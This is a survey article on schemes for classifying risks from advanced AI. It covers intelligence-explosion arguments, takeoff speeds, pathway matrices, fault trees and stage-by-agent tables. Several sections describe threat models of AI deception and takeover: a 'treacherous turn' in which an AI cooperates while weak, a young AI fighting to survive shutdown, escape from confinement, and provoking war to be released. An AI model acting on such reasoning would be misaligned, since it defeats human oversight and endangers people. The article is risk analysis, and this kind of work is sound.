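# Classifying the risks of advanced AI: stages, threats, strategic responses and their use in law

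## Basic terms and the first accounts of stages of machine intelligence, 1962 to 2014

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale. A terrorist could use an AI system to help design a pathogen. A company could release a system that pursues aims its engineers never intended, or rival states could each cut back on safety for fear of falling behind. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to classify these risks since the 1960s, and companies and legislatures joined them in the 2020s. Some of their schemes divide the growth of machine intelligence into stages and list what could go wrong at each. Others sort harms by cause, or sort responses by who would have to cooperate. The choice of scheme has practical consequences because company rules and statutes now impose duties on developers whose models fall into particular categories.

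### What a threat taxonomy is for

A threat taxonomy sorts possible harms from AI into named groups by a stated principle, such as the cause of the harm, the capability of the AI system, or the people in a position to prevent it. People mainly want such a scheme to cover all the risks. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger complained that public debate had focused on two risks, lost jobs and a superintelligent machine with a random goal. Many other dangers had become "orphaned", meaning that researchers had described them in print and then stopped discussing them because of fashion or quarrels between camps. Nobody estimates the probability of an orphaned risk or budgets for it. No one can guarantee that a list is complete, and Turchin and Denkenberger, who collected several dozen scenarios, thought it likely that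 some of the most serious were still missing.

Good categories also overlap as little as possible. Otherwise analysts count one danger twice, or two agencies each assume that the other is dealing with it. Overlap is hard to avoid because a real accident can have several causes. When an Uber self-driving car crashed in 2018, the safety driver had not been watching the road and the software had failed to recognise a pedestrian. Weak regulation and short-sighted management can also contribute to such failures. Turchin and Denkenberger look for the main contributor to an accident and would concentrate prevention there. This approach fails for an arms race, where no single contributor dominates and every participant may be acting sensibly from its own point of view, so they put such interactions in a separate category.

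A taxonomy should also show who ought to act, and when. Turchin and Denkenberger sort risks partly by the power of the AI involved. They assume that power rises with time, so sorting this way lets them estimate how long people have to prepare. They also sort risks by where the decisive agency lies, because this shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. A scheme can easily meet one of these tests at the expense of another, as when a category called "other" covers all the remaining risks but gives no guidance on how to prevent them.

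### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as skilled people, though writers differ on how capable it must be. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often serves as a proxy for its capability because anyone with the records can count it. A *capability threshold* is a level of tested ability at which a company rule or a law requires extra safeguards.

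*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large harm, and each author or law sets its own threshold. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The economist Naudé traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 defined it by events that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe on nearly any definition, but it would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might kill few people and still count as existential. Turchin and Denkenberger reserve "catastrophic" for human extinction or the end of civilisation, a much higher threshold than most laws set, so comparing two estimates of catastrophic risk requires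 first checking the threshold each one uses.

Four more terms concern how harm comes about. *Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. It can result from misalignment or from people gradually handing over decisions. *Structural risk* arises from the interaction of many actors, as in a race, with no single culprit or fault. It differs from *systemic risk*, which in European Union law refers to large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

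Among strategic responses, *coordination* means agreement among developers or states on common limits, checks or shared work. *Control* can mean technical control, which limits what an AI system can do, or state control, which is government power over who may build one. *Delay* means anything that slows, pauses or halts the development of more capable AI.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to the Singularity

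The British mathematician I. J. Good described a rough version of the idea of stages in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a little more. People could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected "explosive" scientific progress to follow, and guessed that it would come in 1978. He allowed that machines might stop improving and remain merely useful for tasks such as retrieving information and writing uninspired music, but he thought this unlikely.

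Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea the form in which later writers repeat it:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
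4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Steps 2 and 3 follow almost directly from the definition. The argument depends mainly on step 4, which the definition does not support because it does not specify how much better each new machine will be or how long it will take to build. Good did not estimate either quantity. If each generation brought half the gain of the one before, for example, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain.

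Most later work on control grew out of the condition in step 5, but Good did not advocate caution. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1962 he had already proposed that sooner or later there should be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would decide to connect themselves into a single machine, and he called this a possible route to world government.

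Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the intelligence explosion its best-known name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the Singularity as a point beyond which existing models of the future must be discarded, and describes four routes to it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might be linked so closely to their machines that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware. Because hardware was improving steadily, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge's range has not yet ended, but the dates Good gave, 1978 and later the end of the twentieth century, passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

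Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast was wrong. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron computes far more than their colleagues believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Progress in hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in machine intelligence.

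Vinge's most useful distinction for later classifiers is between two grades of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He argued that confinement would fail even against the weak grade, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would have years of subjective time to devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to its release. He thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He also expected legal bans to fail, since each advance brings such a large economic and military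 advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. That argument depends on incentives, so it is weaker wherever rivals can verify one another's restraint. Vinge thought people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions, for instance by putting more effort into tools that amplify human intelligence.

### A threshold of self-improvement

These accounts were speculative, and contemporaries treated them that way. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recall that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". They find his scepticism reasonable because no formal framework or observations yet supported such large claims. In the 2000s, a few writers began to use decision theory to reason about AI. One was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the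 Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Yudkowsky (2006) addressed the gap in Good's fourth step in a long chapter on AI, drafted for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which appeared in 2008.

Yudkowsky's model is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The physicists tracked a number called k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. The chain reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi ran the reactor at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky explains that a small share of neutrons emerges about ten seconds late, which lengthens the average time between generations to roughly a tenth of a second. There are therefore about 1,200 generations in two minutes, and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is about 2. Without the late neutrons,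 the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

An AI's self-improvements can be modelled in the same way as the neutrons. If each improvement an AI makes to its own design leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one initial improvement yields about 1,670 in all (1 divided by 0.0006) and the process stops. At 1.0006, it continues until it meets some outside limit. Fermi's team added material slowly and steadily, but the pile's behaviour changed abruptly. Yudkowsky therefore argued that steady progress in AI research does not guarantee that AI itself will progress steadily.

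The analogy turns Good's step 4 into a condition that may or may not hold. It gives no value for k, and k need not stay constant, since the easy improvements may run out. Yudkowsky's other evidence is indirect. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the human prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Under roughly constant evolutionary pressure, these modest differences produced an enormous difference in ability. In a later paper, Yudkowsky recast the matter as growth through "cognitive reinvestment" and described the economics of an intelligence explosion as an open problem.

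He added a reason why the warning might be short. People place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but the two are almost at the same point on a scale that starts with the amoeba. Observers may therefore dismiss every system below the village idiot as stupid, then see machines go from that level to Einstein's within a month or so. Good's ladder is spaced the same way, with the step from lizard to baby much harder than the step from baby to Newton.

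Yudkowsky argues that the move from one stage to the next matters because it changes what programmers can do. During development they are cleverer than the system and can rewrite it without its consent. Afterwards they have to rely on the goals they gave it. His example is a proposal to train machines to value human happiness by recognising smiling faces. A weak system could produce such faces only by pleasing people, so the method would seem to work. A superintelligent system might pass the same test by covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky calls this a technical failure, meaning that the code does not do what its programmers think it does. In a philosophical failure, they build what they intended, but it is the wrong thing to build. He also warns against predicting behaviour from ability alone. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but whether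 it would do so depends on its goals, so a system's stage of capability is not enough to predict a particular catastrophe.

### Forms of superintelligence and speeds of takeoff

Bostrom drew this material together in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) judged markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence by what makes them superior. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster, and so corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. An example would be a vastly larger and better scientific community. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly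 smarter in kind, as a human is smarter than Vinge's dog. Bostrom thought that each form could in time develop the technology to create the others, so the distinction matters more for which form appears first than for the eventual outcome.

*Takeoff* is his word for the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom expressed the speed as a fraction:

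rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Suppose the system does most of its own design work, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, d*I*/d*t* = *aI*, where *a* is a constant, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, d*I*/d*t* = *aI*², and intelligence would become infinite in a finite time if there were no physical limits. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Self-improvement therefore does not by itself imply an explosion. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around the human level, though nobody had measured it, and thought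 a slow takeoff unlikely.

Two further terms describe how a takeoff might change the distribution of power. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create a singleton, but might choose not to or might fail. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and no world government followed.

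Whether one project gets this far ahead depends on how long the takeoff lasts relative to the gap between competitors. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a one-week takeoff long before the rival began. In a twenty-year takeoff, the two would be at similar levels nearly all of the time, and others could catch up. In the extreme case, a small gap can be enough. Yudkowsky imagined one AI that worked out how proteins fold three days before another did, invented molecular manufacturing six hours before it, and used those hours to shut its rival down.

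### How much time a response needs

The length of a takeoff also limits which remedies can work. In a takeoff of three days, no legislature can pass a law, and no government can negotiate a treaty or train an inspector. Only measures already in place can help, such as the goals that developers gave the system, the barriers around it, and any agreement that states had ratified and could enforce at once. Development can be delayed only before the takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts thirty years, people can watch weaker systems fail, write rules and replace the bad ones. Coordination becomes feasible because states have time to build ways of checking on one another. Bostrom's moderate takeoff allows months, which is enough time for alarm, political upheaval and competition between rivals, but hardly enough to test several approaches or solve a hard coordination problem.

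Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need. Some need everyone to cooperate, so a single defector can ruin them, and he considered these unworkable. *Majoritarian* strategies need the cooperation of most of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the members of the United Nations, and he thought they might work if there were decades to carry them out. *Local* strategies need only enough will, talent and money concentrated in one place. He argued that a majoritarian approach to AI assumes that a majority of well-behaved AIs could protect people from a few bad ones, and that the first powerful AI could not do catastrophic damage alone. A fast takeoff undermines the second assumption, so he concluded that the very first such AI had to be made safe.

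Yudkowsky defended planning for a fast takeoff by comparing it to designing a bridge for trucks, which can then also carry cars. This is persuasive for technical control, since a system that stays safe through a sudden jump in intelligence should also stay safe through a gradual rise. It is less persuasive for politics. If a small group hurries to build the first safe superintelligence because it believes only the first will count, it may start a race that everyone would have had time to avoid in a slower takeoff. Yudkowsky did require that a strategy leave people no worse off if the jump never came, and he hoped to switch to a majoritarian strategy in that case.

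### Is intelligence one quantity?

All these accounts describe intelligence as a single scale, with a lizard or an amoeba near the bottom and Newton or Einstein some way up. The main objection is that intelligence is a collection of abilities that can rise separately and in no fixed order. Later events supported this objection. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a superhuman general mind solves protein folding on its way to power. Burden and colleagues recount that the actual breakthrough came while most AI systems could still do only one kind of task. The language models of the early 2020s wrote essays and poems but reasoned inconsistently, so it makes little sense to assign them a single position on the scale.

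Ranking AI systems on a single scale of intelligence is a serious problem for classifying risks, because it puts narrow systems at the bottom, where the risk looks lowest. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a program with no general intelligence could cause a global catastrophe if it were superhuman at finding software vulnerabilities or writing fraudulent emails. They add that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not apply to such a program.

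The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt in an online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate improvements, spread across an economy whose members trade with and copy one another, so that no single project would get far ahead. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a summary of his own position, Yudkowsky answered that a well-designed mind would need so little data that a small team could supply it, and that past a certain point of self-improvement its abilities would jump to near the limits of its hardware.

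Defenders of the intelligence explosion can accept that abilities are uneven. Good's argument requires only the ability to design better machines, so a system that was very bad at poetry could still start the process if it surpassed people at AI research. Muehlhauser (2012), replying to another critic, set a similarly modest requirement, that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Yudkowsky used "intelligence" to mean the broad capacity that separates humans from other species, rather than IQ, which measures small differences among people.

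If this reply is right, an intelligence explosion remains possible, but machines' uneven abilities would still affect its speed. AI research requires running experiments, obtaining chips and judging results as well as having ideas. If machines did nine tenths of the work instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. The reply also does not show that the stages come in a fixed order or that machines reach the human level on a single date. Later schemes, including Turchin and Denkenberger's table and the numbered levels of AGI, therefore add a second dimension to the ladder of stages.

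## Classifying catastrophes by AI capability and by cause, 2015 to 2019

Classifying AI systems only by their stage of capability leaves out why they become dangerous. Equally capable systems can cause disasters because a criminal steals one, because designers make a mistake, or because rival companies pressure each other to rush, and each cause calls for a different remedy. Several researchers therefore included causes in their classifications between 2015 and 2019.

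### Pathways to dangerous AI

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how a system comes to be dangerous in the first place. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted systems by when the danger enters (before or after deployment) and by where it comes from. An external cause may be a deliberate act, a mistake, or something in the system's surroundings. An internal cause is a change that the system makes to itself. Two times and four causes give eight pathways, and Yampolskiy offers examples of each:

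| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds an autonomous weapon, or a saboteur alters the code | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical system |
| By mistake | Designers choose goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers extract a complete AI from a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
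| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A superhuman system acts harmless until it can take over |

Some of these are far-fetched, and Yampolskiy concedes that a cosmic ray is very unlikely to turn a friendly system hostile. Others need only a small change. For example, swapping a plus for a minus in the function that scores a system's success could make a program for curing cancer maximise the number of cases instead.

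Yampolskiy thought a machine becoming self-aware and rebelling, as in films, was probably the least likely pathway to dangerous AI. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), lists deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and the environment as much more likely causes. He ranked deliberate malice as the most dangerous, because someone building a harmful AI on purpose can give it every other kind of flaw. He added that sceptics who regard the dangers of AI as side effects that may never appear in finished systems have no answer to a system designed to do harm.

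The argument shows how much harm malicious design could do, but not how much of the total risk it accounts for. Malicious designers have the same trouble as anyone else getting an AI to do what they want, whereas any developer can make a mistake. Yampolskiy also thought little could be done about malicious design until the law made it a crime. Lawmakers would then have to distinguish a malevolent AI from a merely effective weapon.

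He acknowledges that a fault can enter both before and after deployment and that most of the problems fit several cells, so he put each one where he thought it most likely to occur. The date of deployment means little for a system that keeps rewriting itself, so he suggests dividing its history at the point where it reaches human-level ability instead. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that the matrix aims to cover every pathway regardless of its likelihood or severity, so it cannot show how to allocate a budget. Its simplicity still made it useful, and *The AI risk repository* (2024) took it as the starting point for its own classification of causes. The matrix has no cell for competition between developers, since "environment" covers things like cosmic rays and signals from space rather than markets or rival states.

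### Fault trees

Yampolskiy's matrix assigns each danger to one cause, but a catastrophe may require several things to go wrong together. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) represents such combinations with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to analyse the safety of nuclear power plants. The analyst puts the disaster at the top and works down, asking at each level what would have to happen to produce the event above. An AND gate means all the events below it must occur, while an OR gate means any one is enough.

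The disaster at the top of Barrett and Baum's tree is a superintelligence that gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. People create a "seed AI", a system able to start improving itself.
3. Containment fails, so the resulting superintelligence gains its decisive advantage.
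4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six, so preventing any one of them prevents this catastrophe. Further down, the tree has OR gates. For example, people might create a seed AI by inventing a new design or by copying a human brain in software. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. Barrett and Baum also marked where interventions would act. Boards that review risky research could affect whether anyone builds a seed AI. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with a slow takeoff, but would be little use in a fast one.

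If the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the others, the gates follow two formulas:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that containment fails with probability 0.5, that people fail to make the AI's goals safe with probability 0.4, and that the AI fails to make its own goals safe with probability 0.5. If the other three conditions are certain, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10. Suppose also that a separate route to catastrophe, such as a computer virus with some AI abilities that wrecks infrastructure worldwide, has probability 0.05. The probability that neither route leads to catastrophe is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the total risk is 0.145. Adding 0.10 and 0.05 would give 0.15 because it would double-count the 0.005 chance that both happen.

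According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, a fault tree also helps analysts find critical failure pathways, or minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the disaster, but would not be enough if any one event were removed. The example has two: the three failures together, and the virus alone. Halving the probability of any one of the three failures lowers the total risk from 0.145 to about 0.10, while halving the virus's probability lowers it only to about 0.12.

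All this depends on choosing the right gates, and sometimes nobody knows which gate is right. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of measure that developers might build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to further training, and a catch-all for other measures. If any one of them would be enough, safety fails only when all four fail. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any one of them does. With an illustrative failure probability of 0.5 for each, the chance that safety fails is about 0.06 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. Barrett and Baum therefore draw an "AND/OR?" gate for these measures and name the combination needed for safe goals as a key uncertainty.

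Their account of containment shows how easily AND and OR gates can be confused. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, but then write that the AI gains a decisive advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. Only the AND version fits their definition of containment, since a superintelligence that stays confined has not gained a decisive advantage.

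### Putting numbers in the tree

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because many of the inputs were too uncertain. A year later, in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) tried using probabilities to analyze a dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel replied that an AI of middling ability could not sustain such complicated deception and would reveal its bad values before then. He was also more hopeful than Bostrom that people could teach an AI human values and that an AI might develop acceptable values by itself.

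Baum and colleagues translated these positions into probabilities for three of the six conditions and set the other three to 1:

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The worked example above uses the inputs from Goertzel's column. Baum and colleagues got about 0.25 when they weighted each position by how convincing they found it. They warn that some inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that setting three conditions to 1 probably makes the answer too high. They valued the breakdown more than the total because it shows where two experts disagree. On these figures, the two experts differ most on whether people can give an AI safe goals.

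The multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. The general rule for three events is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Suppose that half of all projects are hurried. In a hurried project, containment fails with probability 0.9 and the developers' attempt at safe goals fails with probability 0.7. In a careful project, each fails with probability 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, as in the worked example, but hurry makes both failures more likely, so they tend to occur together. If the AI still fails to correct its own goals half the time, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.16, rather than the 0.10 obtained by assuming independence. With the virus added, the total rises from 0.145 to about 0.20. The three separate probabilities, 0.5,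 0.4 and 0.5, establish only that the joint probability is between 0 and 0.4. At an OR gate, assuming independence overstates the risk instead, because when routes tend to occur together, it is less likely that at least one will occur.

Safeguards can also affect more than one condition. Baum and colleagues give the example of confinement, such as keeping an AI off the internet and inside a shielded room. This makes escape less likely, but it may also deprive the AI of contact with people, from which it could learn their values. If strict confinement cut the first probability from 0.5 to 0.4 and raised the second from 0.4 to 0.5, the product would stay at 0.10, so confinement would not reduce the risk.

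A single probability also hides how much of it rests on evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die that has only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one face is known to have a star, so the evidence in favour supports just 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four faces could have stars, since only two are known to be blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.25 may likewise have strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. Lohn argues that ignorance matters far more than randomness in AI risk. Fault trees are therefore more reliable for showing what would have to go wrong than for calculating how likely it is.

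### A table of stages and agents

Turchin and Denkenberger, whose paper appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in May 2018, widened the range of catastrophes well beyond a superintelligence that seizes control. Like Yampolskiy they crossed time with cause, but on a much finer grid. The rows of their table follow the growth of AI's power through three ages:

- *Narrow AI* has no general intelligence. Its substages are the systems of 2018 and "robotic brains", which have some command of language and control machines such as military drones and home robots.
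- *Young AI* is slightly above human level, improves itself, and must fight for its own survival. It begins as seed AI and may then make a treacherous turn. After that it is "jailed" while its creators still control it, and "hidden" once it has escaped into the internet but cannot yet take over the world.
- *Mature AI* begins as a singleton that rules the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy.

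The columns show whose action, or inaction, leads to the catastrophe. Three columns cover people acting alone, who may make errors, commit acts of terror or gamble "rationally". The quotation marks are there because each gambler ignores how many others are taking the same small chance of disaster. One column is for the AI's own errors and bugs. Three more concern relations between people and an AI that has goals of its own: it may not share human values, it may misinterpret them, or it may faithfully serve malevolent people. Another column is for the interaction of many agents. The last two have no agent, and cover tools that merely answer questions and harm that follows because AI is absent. With the columns grouped and the rows merged, some of the scenarios fall as follows:

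| | People | AI's own errors | People and AI | Many agents | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Swarms of killer drones | Ransomware that improves itself | | An automated economy that no longer needs people | A super-addictive drug |
| Young AI | | | An AI causes a disaster in order to escape | Robots replace people | Simulations without consciousness replace people |
| Mature AI | | A ruling AI halts | A paperclip maximiser | A cold war between two AIs | |

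The ransomware scenario extends two real outbreaks of 2017, WannaCry and Petya. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a virus that uses the ransoms it collects to pay people to spread it and add to its abilities. It would need little intelligence. They think a virus confined to one sector would not threaten extinction, but that many viruses at once, or one that could adapt to nearly every computer, might.

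The "jailed" substage includes disasters that an AI causes in order to escape. For example, an AI might provoke a nuclear war so that its operators release it in the hope that it will help them win. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a young AI is dangerous because it is short of time, since its owners may switch it off or send a copy of it to hunt it down. Whatever its final goals, it first needs safety and resources. A benevolent AI would therefore behave at this stage almost like a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. If so, observers could learn little about a young AI's final goals from its behaviour.

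They also estimated how long a lead the first such AI would have. They assumed that about 100 teams would succeed at evenly spaced times within two years, which puts about seven days between successes. That might be too short for a decisive lead, so several takeoffs could overlap and the AIs might go to war. The figure depends entirely on the assumptions. With ten serious teams, the same calculation gives more than two months.

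A ruling AI might halt because of a hardware fault, because it has finished its task, or because it has concluded that its goals are arbitrary. Everything it ran would then stop, possibly including electricity, food supply and defences against other AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger considered this improbable. They expected the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gained global power.

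### What the table revealed

Turchin and Denkenberger write that the classification revealed several neglected risks: bioterrorists who use narrow AI, viruses with narrow AI, threats from young AI, wars between AIs (even two benevolent ones) and the halting of a mature AI. They are most worried about the viruses and young AI, because these could come soonest and methods for aligning a more advanced AI would not prevent them.

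The grid deserves only part of the credit, because young AI stands out for having its own rows, and many of the other scenarios came from earlier papers, online posts and novels. About two thirds of the 80 cells in the full table are empty, which may mean that a scenario is impossible or that nobody has thought of one. For instance, the cell for deliberate human action and a jailed AI is empty, although Yampolskiy had already described hackers or machine-rights campaigners helping an unsafe AI escape its laboratory. An analyst could use the table to look for such gaps systematically, which a plain list does not allow.

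The order of the rows is also open to question. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that an AI starts to improve itself at about the human level, but Barrett and Baum's tree includes a "self-improvement specialist", which is good at coding and AI research though below human level in most respects. Developers of such a system would face the problems of young AI while it still looked like narrow AI.

### The borrowed timeline

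Turchin and Denkenberger based their dates on a 2016 survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and made no forecast of their own. The combined answers of the 352 machine-learning researchers who responded gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, by 2061. Turchin and Denkenberger dated robotic brains to 2024 at the earliest, human-level AI to 2061 and the singleton to 2100. The last date seems inconsistent with their text, which allows only weeks to years for the steps that follow seed AI.

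They also misreported one result, writing that around 10 per cent of researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023. Grace and colleagues had found a combined probability of 10 per cent that it would arrive within nine years, by 2025. That could be true even if no respondent expected human-level AI by then, as long as most gave it a small chance. The lack of human-level AI in 2025 does not refute a forecast of 10 per cent.

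The survey's forecasts for mathematics were far too late. Its median dates were about 2050 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, and about 2060 for routinely and autonomously producing theorems worthy of the top journals. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved famous open conjectures, although no system could do every human task better and more cheaply. Progress in the robotic-brain row was also too uneven for a single date to describe, since fluent language models arrived before capable home robots.

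Forecasts have since moved closer. A survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), still gave 2060 for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, so Turchin and Denkenberger's choice was normal for its time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest large survey of experts gives 2047, while prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues caution that the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The change still matters for a table whose rows are supposed to show how long people have to prepare. In 2018 the young AI row appeared to be 40 years away, and few planners would now count on having 20.

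### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019 many analysts divided the risks more simply, into misuse by people and accidents in which a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They proposed adding a structural perspective to examine how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology.

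They used the First World War as an example. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railway timetables helped bring about the war by forcing governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could do harm even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it easier to track submarines and missiles, a state might fear losing its weapons and escalate first in a crisis. In this scenario from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, AI raises the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. They leave open how plausible the scenario is.

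Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a technical accident. Turchin and Denkenberger attributed the 2018 Uber crash mainly to poor recognition of pedestrians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that later investigations found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better recognition would not have helped, so looking for one main contributor had led to the wrong remedy.

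Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate agency from structure by asking whether a danger would remain if one person or organisation behaved differently. If it would largely disappear, the analyst should concentrate on that actor. If it would stay about the same, because someone else would soon do the same thing, the incentives have to change. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

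Turchin and Denkenberger's table already had a column for the interaction of many agents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also use structure to look at accidents and misuse, which makes it better for explaining harm than for classifying it. Some structural pressure contributes to nearly every accident, so a catalogue would have to list the Uber crash under both accident and structure.

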